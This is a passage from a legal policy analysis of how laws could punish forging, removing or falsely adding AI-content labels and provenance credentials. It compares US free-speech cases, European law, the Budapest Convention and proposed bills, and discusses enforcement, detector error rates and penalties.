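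The law would have to allow for honest mistakes. A viewer might put an "AI" caption on a genuine video because a detection tool had flagged it, and judging by NewsGuard's tests of these tools, such mistakes would be common. Requiring proof that the viewer knew the caption was false would protect them, although Breyer warned that people may still keep quiet for fear that a prosecutor will misread a careless remark.

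Requiring intent to deceive also protects art and parody. An artist might hang real war photographs under forged AI labels to show how readily people dismiss them, and explain this at the gallery door. Breyer read the medal law as covering only lies that the speaker wanted people to believe, and even the Swisher dissenters would have exempted art, theatre and political expression.

The offence would be most dangerous in political disputes. A police chief could press for charges against a critic who called a flattering video fake, but ignore supporters who said the same about an embarrassing one. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by punishing only people who forge a mark or record, not those who merely write "this is AI" in a comment.

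The Swisher majority saw no real difference between displaying a symbol and making the same claim in words, so a court might ask why lawmakers treat the two differently. Lawmakers have no very good answer for a pasted logo, which anyone can copy just as anyone can buy a medal. A forged machine-readable record is different from a written comment because software acts on the record, and California's large platforms will soon have to show it to viewers. A forged signed record is also much harder to obtain than a medal, so it is much stronger evidence of the lie.

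### An offence of removing a credential to deceive

A court could well treat a ban on removing credentials as a restriction on speech under the First Amendment, even though removal is an act that leaves no statement behind. The Swisher majority looked at why the government wanted to punish the conduct, and a ban on removal exists mostly to keep viewers from drawing wrong conclusions from the missing record.

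The version of the law safest from a free-speech challenge would follow the 2013 medal law and require intent to gain something. The COPIED Act's link to an "unfair or deceptive act" is a similar limit. Both would cover a dealer in fake wartime photographs, but neither would clearly cover someone who strips the provenance record from a fake flood video just to frighten people.

Breyer's opinion suggests a way to cover the flood video. He noted that laws against false reports of crimes and catastrophes apply only where substantial public harm is foreseeable or very likely. An offence of removing an AI record could have the same limit. It would then cover removing the record from a video that sent people fleeing across a bridge, but not from one that only annoyed them.

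Anonymous speakers need an express exception. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, which the state had used to fine a woman for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A law that stopped the documentary filmmaker from deleting her name from her own footage would also restrict anonymous speech, so the First Amendment gives lawmakers another reason to limit the offence to the AI statement.

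Lawmakers could also target companies that sell removal tools, as the surviving part of the medal law targets unauthorised sellers. Restrictions on trade are easier to defend than restrictions on speech. But newsrooms need ways to remove metadata, so the rule would have to cover only tools that sellers design or advertise for deception.

### Laws that require a label

Requiring a label raises the opposite free-speech problem, because it makes people say something. Christopher Kohls, a satirist known as "Mr. Reagan", and the satirical site The Babylon Bee challenged a California election law, AB 2839, on this ground among others. The law allowed lawsuits over "materially deceptive" AI content about campaigns and exempted satire only if it carried a label. The label's text had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video, so in some videos it would have filled the screen.

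John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, blocked most of California's deepfake law in October 2024 and permanently barred its enforcement on 29 August 2025. He found that it discriminated by content and viewpoint (Daily Journal, *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, 2025), and said that deepfakes "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat" (The Washington Times, 2025). He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, but thought that the law was not the least restrictive way to serve that interest and that it both censored and compelled speech (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’*, 2025).

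This is one trial judge's ruling on an unusually demanding label, and other courts may disagree. The free-speech scholar Eugene Volokh told the Washington Times (2024) that some might treat deepfakes differently from ordinary lies. Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that state laws on AI in elections have not converged on a common approach.

On 5 August 2025, Mendez had also struck down AB 2655, a related law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) explains that he relied on Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. Platforms might try the same argument against California's duty to preserve credentials. Their case would be weaker, since that duty concerns what they do to a file and doesn't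 require them to take anything down. Congress could avoid the problem by writing an exception to Section 230 into a federal law.

Businesses have less protection against compelled disclosure than satirists do. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised no-win-no-fee services to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. A state may require a business to disclose such factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court rejected a notice that California imposed on unlicensed pregnancy centres, partly because the required text could drown out a centre's own message.

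California's hidden mark fits the business rule much better than the parody label did, because it has an AI company state facts about its own product and takes up no space on the screen. Its weakest point is probably minor editing, since a photographer who had erased a paper cup from a picture could reasonably dispute an AI notice on it. Courts have given some sign that they will accept disclosure duties on AI companies. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court denied the AI company xAI an injunction against a different California law, which makes developers disclose what is in their training data. The state has urged the appeals court to uphold that decision.

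### Proportionality in Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but lets governments restrict it if the restriction is set out in law, serves a listed aim such as protecting other people's reputation or rights, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights then asks whether the restriction is proportionate, partly by looking at how severe the penalty is. This is closer to Breyer's test, for which he also used the word "proportionality", than to Kennedy's. European judges do not begin by presuming that a law aimed at a particular kind of content is invalid.

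A European country would therefore have more freedom to punish someone who knowingly put an AI label on a witness's real video. But the court protects some people who spread forgeries. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), a lawyer had given out a few copies of a forged newspaper announcing the death of the president, who was running for re-election. A Ukrainian court gave him a suspended five-year prison sentence. The European court found a violation of Article 10, noting that he had not produced the forgery and that nobody had proved he meant to deceive voters. Someone who reposted a video without knowing that its AI label was forged would have an even stronger defence.

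## What the cases share, where they differ, and what enforcement would require

American and European judges would let legislatures punish some misuse of AI marks, but not necessarily in the way governments punish misuse of the red cross. The table compares the red cross with eight other marks on the six features of emblem protection. AI marks have very few of these features.

| Mark | Law reserves the sign | Somebody decides who may show it | Misuse unlawful without deception | Law covers imitations | Criminal penalties | Treaty obliges states to act |
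|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital emblem | Not yet | Planned | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| British hallmark | Yes | Assay offices | For removal, not for counterfeiting | In trademarks | Yes | Paris Convention, for trademarks only |
| US certification mark | Once registered | The owner | No, needs likely confusion | If likely to confuse | For counterfeits sold for gain | General trademark treaties |
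| "cr" icon | Unclear | C2PA approves products, but its rules for the icon are unclear | No | Unclear | None of its own | No |
| EU AI icon | No | No | No | Imitation is lawful | No, only fines for missing labels | No |
| China's AI labels | No | No | No, needs malice or harm | Fabricated labels count | Only through other laws | No |
| India's AI labels | No | No | Yes, for platforms that allow removal | No | No, platforms lose immunity | No |
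| California's hidden mark | No | No | Yes, for large platforms from 2027 | No | No, $5,000 a day | No |

### How AI marks differ from the red cross

Few people may display the red cross, whereas the EU, China and India make AI labels compulsory and let anyone use them. If a government required both a label and permission to use it, an estate agent who used AI to add furniture to a photo of an empty flat would need a permit before labelling the photo.

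The red cross obliges soldiers to hold fire, whereas an AI label informs viewers without requiring them to act, so there is less reason to punish a false label that has fooled nobody. Machine-readable records are a partial exception, because Chinese and Californian rules require platforms to act on them. A forged record, like a false red cross, triggers a response before anyone has judged whether it is true.

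Nearly all misuse of the red cross consists of showing it where it doesn't belong. A hospital that takes its emblem down deceives nobody, and the designers of the digital emblem insist on its right to do so. People abuse AI marks both by removing them to pass off a fake and by adding them to discredit a real recording. British hallmarking law bans both removal and counterfeiting, which makes it a closer model than the Geneva Conventions. But a ban on removing provenance credentials could harm privacy because, unlike hallmarks, they can reveal where someone was and when.

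### One protest photograph under eight sets of rules

Suppose a freelance photographer takes a picture of a police officer hitting a protester. She uses no AI, and her camera attaches a credential with her name, the place and the time. Three people then misuse the picture, none of them for money.

- A reposter deletes the credential and publishes the photograph as his own.
- A forger uses AI to put a petrol bomb in the protester's hand. He removes the AI tool's marks and signs the result with a certificate stolen from somebody else's camera, so that checking software reports an untouched photograph.
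- A false labeller writes an AI record into the original file and pastes an AI icon in the corner, so that people will dismiss what the officer did.

| Rules | Who is liable for stripping | Who is liable for forging | Who is liable for the false AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emblem-style ban on unauthorised icons | Nobody | The forger, if he shows the icon | The false labeller |
| EU AI Act | Nobody | Nobody, if the forger acts privately | Nobody |
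| China's measures | Nobody, though copyright law may cover the reposter | The forger, for deleting the AI labels | The false labeller |
| India's rules | Nobody | The platform may lose immunity if it knowingly leaves the fake up | Nobody |
| California's Act, from 2027 | Only a large platform that knowingly strips the credential itself | Nobody | Nobody |
| Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act | The reposter, if he knew it would hide his copying | The forger, if he gave a false author to hide his copying | Nobody |
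| COPIED Act, if Congress passes it | A large platform that strips the credential, and the reposter if his deception affects commerce | The forger, if his deception affects commerce | Probably nobody |
| AI Labeling Act, if Congress passes it | Nobody | The forger | Probably the false labeller |

California's rules could even help the forger, because a large platform might have to tell viewers that a camera took the picture with the petrol bomb. Italy's 2025 deepfake law, which is not in the table, might apply to the forger because the protester could show unjust harm.

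The AI Labeling Act is the closest thing to a draft of the narrower offence, which punishes particular acts and leaves the sign open to everyone. The U.S. Senate text prohibits knowingly adding a false disclosure, or other false provenance information, with the intent or "substantial likelihood" of deceiving someone. A separate clause prohibits distributing, for financial benefit, genuine content with an AI disclosure or AI content without its disclosure. Someone who deletes the AI record from a fake flood video and posts the video for free, without adding anything false, therefore seems to escape both clauses. The bill less clearly covers the false labeller than the forger, because it protects the disclosures it requires, and it doesn't require one on a real photograph.

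The photographer also couldn't sue under the AI Labeling Act, which allows suits only by the federal government, the states, and AI companies or platforms harmed by the violation. The US Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (COPIED Act, 2025) is better for her because it gives the owner of a work with provenance information four years to sue after discovering that the information was removed. It also resolves the doubt about wholly AI-generated content by defining provenance information as the history of any "piece of digital content", copyrighted or not. But only owners of works of authorship can sue privately, so government lawyers would have to bring most cases about stripped AI labels.

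### How far forgery law already reaches

Article 7 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to make computer-related forgery a crime. A person commits this offence by entering, altering, deleting or suppressing data, intentionally and without right, in a way that produces inauthentic data. The person must also intend the data to be treated as authentic for legal purposes.

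The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that authenticity concerns at least who issued the data, whether or not the contents are true. The man who edited a petrol bomb into the protester's hand used a stolen certificate, so his file appears to come from someone who never issued it. The AI-generated image of a pug that a Nikon camera signed would probably fall outside this minimum, because the signature did come from the camera and only the claim was false. Countries may also protect the genuineness of the contents.

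Article 7 covers deleting data as well as inventing it, since the drafters compared deletion to falsifying a genuine document. It could apply if somebody strips the AI record from a video and submits the video to a court.

The main limit is the phrase "for legal purposes". It covers legal transactions and legally relevant documents, so the forger would be liable if he sent his picture to prosecutors as evidence against the protester. He probably wouldn't be if he only posted it to turn people against the protest. The courtroom example is realistic. *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (Peralta Gutiérrez, 2026) describes a California housing dispute in which the judge concluded that generative AI had produced a video submitted as evidence.

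Article 7 also does not help against the websites that removed Sora's logo. The convention's offence of supplying tools for cybercrime covers tools for hacking, interception and interference with data or systems, but not tools for forgery.

A country could therefore provide much of this protection by amending its forgery law to cover false records of origin that the public relies on, whether or not a legal matter is at stake. That might satisfy governments that dislike laws about particular technologies. Peralta Gutiérrez reports that the Netherlands, for example, writes its criminal prohibitions to apply regardless of how someone produced the content.

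### For and against a protected sign

Legal protection makes most sense for an icon that only software that checks provenance credentials may show. Few organisations would need permission to use it, and no law would require anyone else to. Misuse would mostly mean showing the icon without permission, as it does with the red cross. People scrolling through a feed are also a little like a soldier who sees a red cross in battle, because they see the icon for a second and rarely click on it to check.

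Enforcement would not require the original file or proof of the poster's intent, and honest businesses could help. Stacy and colleagues describe a Swedish seller of first-aid products that sued two competitors for putting red crosses or similar signs on their goods. The seller won, partly because the court found the practice misleading under EU consumer law. A maker of checking software would have the same motive to pursue a rival that showed the icon without checking anything.

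However, a protected icon would have stopped almost none of the documented abuse. The Sora removal sites took marks away, and eight platforms discarded a credential without showing a false one. Checking software would lawfully display the protected icon even on the forged protest picture, because its signature is valid until someone reports the theft. The icon's legal protection would then make the fake more convincing.

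Emblem rules can also restrict satire. In Germany, authorities seized a former Red Cross ambulance that somebody had repainted with black crosses and skulls, changing "Deutsches Rotes Kreuz" to "Deutsches Totes Kreuz" (German Dead Cross). According to Stacy and colleagues, a court in Bautzen thought that a casual observer might still connect the vehicle with the Red Cross, and the owner's appeal to artistic freedom failed. A strict ban on the "cr" icon could similarly restrict the cartoonist who pastes it onto a unicorn.

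Reserving an icon for software is still defensible despite these objections, but it would be a small measure. The objections are much stronger against reserving an AI label, because everyone has to be able to use one.

### For a narrower offence

The best argument for a narrower offence is that it could cover both the person who strips the AI record from a fake and the person who adds one to the protest photograph. The offence depends on what the person did and why, so it could apply whether the mark is an icon, a watermark or a signed record. Honest users would need no licence. An intent requirement would also give the law a better chance in American courts than a ban on display, and it would keep the unicorn cartoonist from being liable.

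Fraud and defamation law leave a gap here, because the photographer can't prove she lost money and the label on her picture may never mention her. Forgery law has long punished people for making false documents even when the victim has lost nothing, and her file now works like a document because platforms act on what is recorded in it.

The main obstacle to enforcement is proving intent. China's regulators have apparently publicised no case of a deleted or forged label. In a country of that size, officials have probably noticed some forgeries, so the offence is probably difficult to prove. A legislature that adopted the same offence without investigators, records and a way to settle disputes would probably have no cases to publicise either.

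### Acts, intent and exceptions

An offence built from the better parts of these laws would cover four acts:

1. Forging an AI mark or record and attaching it to content that AI neither made nor altered.
2. Removing or falsifying the statement that AI made or altered the content.
3. Signing a record with a key that one has no right to use, or getting a device to sign a false one.
4. Selling a tool designed mainly for any of these acts and marketed for it.

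For the first three, the prosecutor should have to prove that the person knew the facts and intended to deceive. The AI Labeling Act's alternative standard, a "substantial likelihood" of deception, is too low because it could cover the artist who hangs real war photographs under false AI labels, knowing that some visitors will leave before reading the explanation at the door. In the United States, the offence would also need a link to harm.

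The Budapest Convention's drafters debated at length how to treat tools that also have honest uses. A ban limited to exclusively criminal tools would have been almost impossible to apply, and a ban on every tool a criminal might use would have been too broad. They settled on tools objectively designed or adapted "primarily" for an offence, and required intent that somebody use them for one. The same wording would cover a site that advertises Sora logo removal but not screenshot software.

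The law needs an express privacy exception so that people can delete personal details from their own files. The Council of Europe's report already treats altering routing data to keep communications anonymous as a legitimate protection of privacy, though countries may punish people who do it to hide a crime.

Researchers need an exemption too. The AI Labeling Act lets anyone acting in good faith remove, add or tamper with a disclosure to test how robust it is. The COPIED Act exempts only platforms that do research to improve their own security, so it would not cover outsiders such as Golaszewski's team. South Africa's emblem law exempts genuine research and news reporting. That exemption would also suit AI marks, since reporters sometimes have to show a forged label to expose it.

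Satire and accidental removal of a label or credential are easier cases because neither involves an intent to deceive. An express exception for both would still reassure people who can't afford a lawyer. Peralta Gutiérrez suggests excluding legitimate artistic, satirical, journalistic and research uses from any European recommendation on criminal deepfakes. Sweden's emblem law excludes liability in minor cases, and the Budapest Convention lets countries leave out petty misconduct.

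### A keeper, a register and quick revocation

Someone should publish what an AI label means and object when people misuse it, but the label doesn't need to be licensed. For the EU icon, the European Commission could take on this role, using terms like those for the European flag.

If only software that checks credentials may display an icon, the icon's owner needs stricter rules, because a company that loses permission to use it may lose customers. The American rules for certification marks would suit this case, since they bar owners from selling the goods they certify and from discriminating. Companies should also have a right of appeal to someone outside C2PA. Software should be free to accept more than one list of trusted signers, as attackers are when they check a digital emblem.

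The keeper's register should list signing keys, the organisations behind them, and the dates on which each key became trusted and stopped being trusted, but not photographs or photographers. A photographer who wants protection against false AI labels could have an independent service time-stamp the hash of her file. This would help prove that her version existed before the labelled one without revealing the picture, though it couldn't prove that the picture was genuine.

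A company that learns that someone has stolen a signing key, or that a device signs false records, should have to revoke the certificate within 24 hours, the limit European law sets for qualified signature providers. Verification software should have to check for revocations and report them. Genuine pictures signed during a fault should carry a warning such as "signed while this camera model had a known flaw", because declaring them all invalid would punish the photographers for the manufacturer's mistake.

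### What platforms would have to do

Most lost marks disappear on platforms, so requiring platforms to preserve the AI statement, while letting uploaders decide whether to keep personal details, would protect more marks than prosecution would. The AI Labeling Act includes a version of this requirement, and its machine-readable disclosure would not have to identify the user.

Platforms also need a quick way to correct false AI labels. The photographer should be able to send the platform her original file and have the notice changed to "disputed" within a day, because the seven days India normally allows are too long for news. *Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations*, a Chinese law article, criticises China's measures for providing no remedies and calls for a rule on wrong labels. The AI Labeling Act addresses the wider problem, though vaguely, and would require platforms to try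 in good faith to counter the "liar's dividend", the advantage people caught on camera gain when they can call real footage fake.

A platform should be liable if it ignored a well-documented complaint, but not if it made an honest mistake and corrected it, because liability for corrected mistakes would give platforms a reason to stop labelling altogether.

### Proving a forgery

If regulators used detection software to look for offenders, most of the files it flagged could be false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency scans 1,000,000 files, of which 5,000 (0.5 percent) are forged. If its detector catches 90 percent of the forgeries and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other files, it will flag 4,500 forged files and 9,950 that are not forged.

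- It flags 4,500 of the 5,000 forged files.
- It also flags 9,950 of the 995,000 honest files.
- In total it flags 14,450 files, of which 31 percent are forged.

Most of the people accused would be innocent, as they would be if a detector were run over every registered human-made book. Real tools can be much less accurate. If the detector wrongly flagged 13.33 percent of honest files, as the AI-image tools that NewsGuard tested did with real images, it would flag about 133,000 honest files, and only about 3 percent of all flagged files would be forged.

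The same detector is far more useful on files that someone has already challenged. If 300 out of 1,000 disputed files are forged, it flags 270 of them and only seven genuine ones, so about 97 percent of its flags are correct. An agency should therefore start from complaints and use the detector to decide which to investigate first, but it should never impose a penalty based on a flag alone.

Better evidence comes from records made before the dispute. The photographer has her original file, and the platform has a record of which account uploaded the altered one. An AI company can say whether its system made a picture if it keeps logs, as Chinese providers must when they issue a copy without a visible label. The EU's Code of Practice calls for detectors to return signed results, which could prove that a fake still had its mark on a certain date. Logs can also expose people who did nothing wrong,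 so investigators should need a court order to link a file to a user.

### Penalties

For most offenders, civil penalties are enough. Under the AI Labeling Act, the government could choose between up to $2,500 for each act and up to $25,000 for each violation. A court could triple the penalty for a repeat offence within three years and reduce it for people who had no reason to know they were breaking the law. The choice matters for removal sites, because a site that had stripped the labels from 10,000 videos could face up to $25 million if the court counted each video as a separate act.

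Courts could also seize and destroy the equipment used, but the bill bars them from restraining speech in advance. Under the bill, the photographer could not claim a fixed sum without proving her loss, though section 1202 would let her do so if someone removed her name.

Prison terms should depend on what the forgery was for, as they do in French emblem law. The Philippines also punishes misuse of the protective emblem more heavily than misuse of the indicative one. Someone who forged a credential to frame the protester would then face a heavier sentence than someone who forged one to win an argument online.

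### Offenders abroad

The forger may live in another country, which can usually help only if his conduct is a crime there too. The Budapest Convention is a good start. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* counts 134 states, or 69 percent of UN members, whose criminal law largely matched the convention's standards by December 2025. The United Nations convention on cybercrime also has a forgery offence, in Article 12. But shared forgery laws don't help much with a picture posted only to mislead the public, because Article 7 of the Budapest Convention covers only forgeries meant to be treated as authentic for legal purposes.

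A new treaty on AI marks looks unlikely soon. Sixteen European delegations answered a Council of Europe questionnaire about deepfakes in January 2026. Peralta Gutiérrez reports that twelve supported an international instrument, but eleven thought a non-binding recommendation suitable and only three chose a new convention. Eight wanted an instrument to cover deepfakes that seriously damage a person's reputation, while one thought this too broad to be safe for free expression. The questionnaire did not cover removing or forging marks. The Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026) gave a separate group until 31 October 2026 to map the links between AI, cybercrime and electronic evidence and to propose further steps.

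Measures that don't require an arrest can work across borders much sooner. Verification software in any country can reject a revoked certificate, and a platform can correct a false label for all its users at once. Neither would punish the forger, but the photographer probably cares more about people believing her picture while the protest is still in the news.
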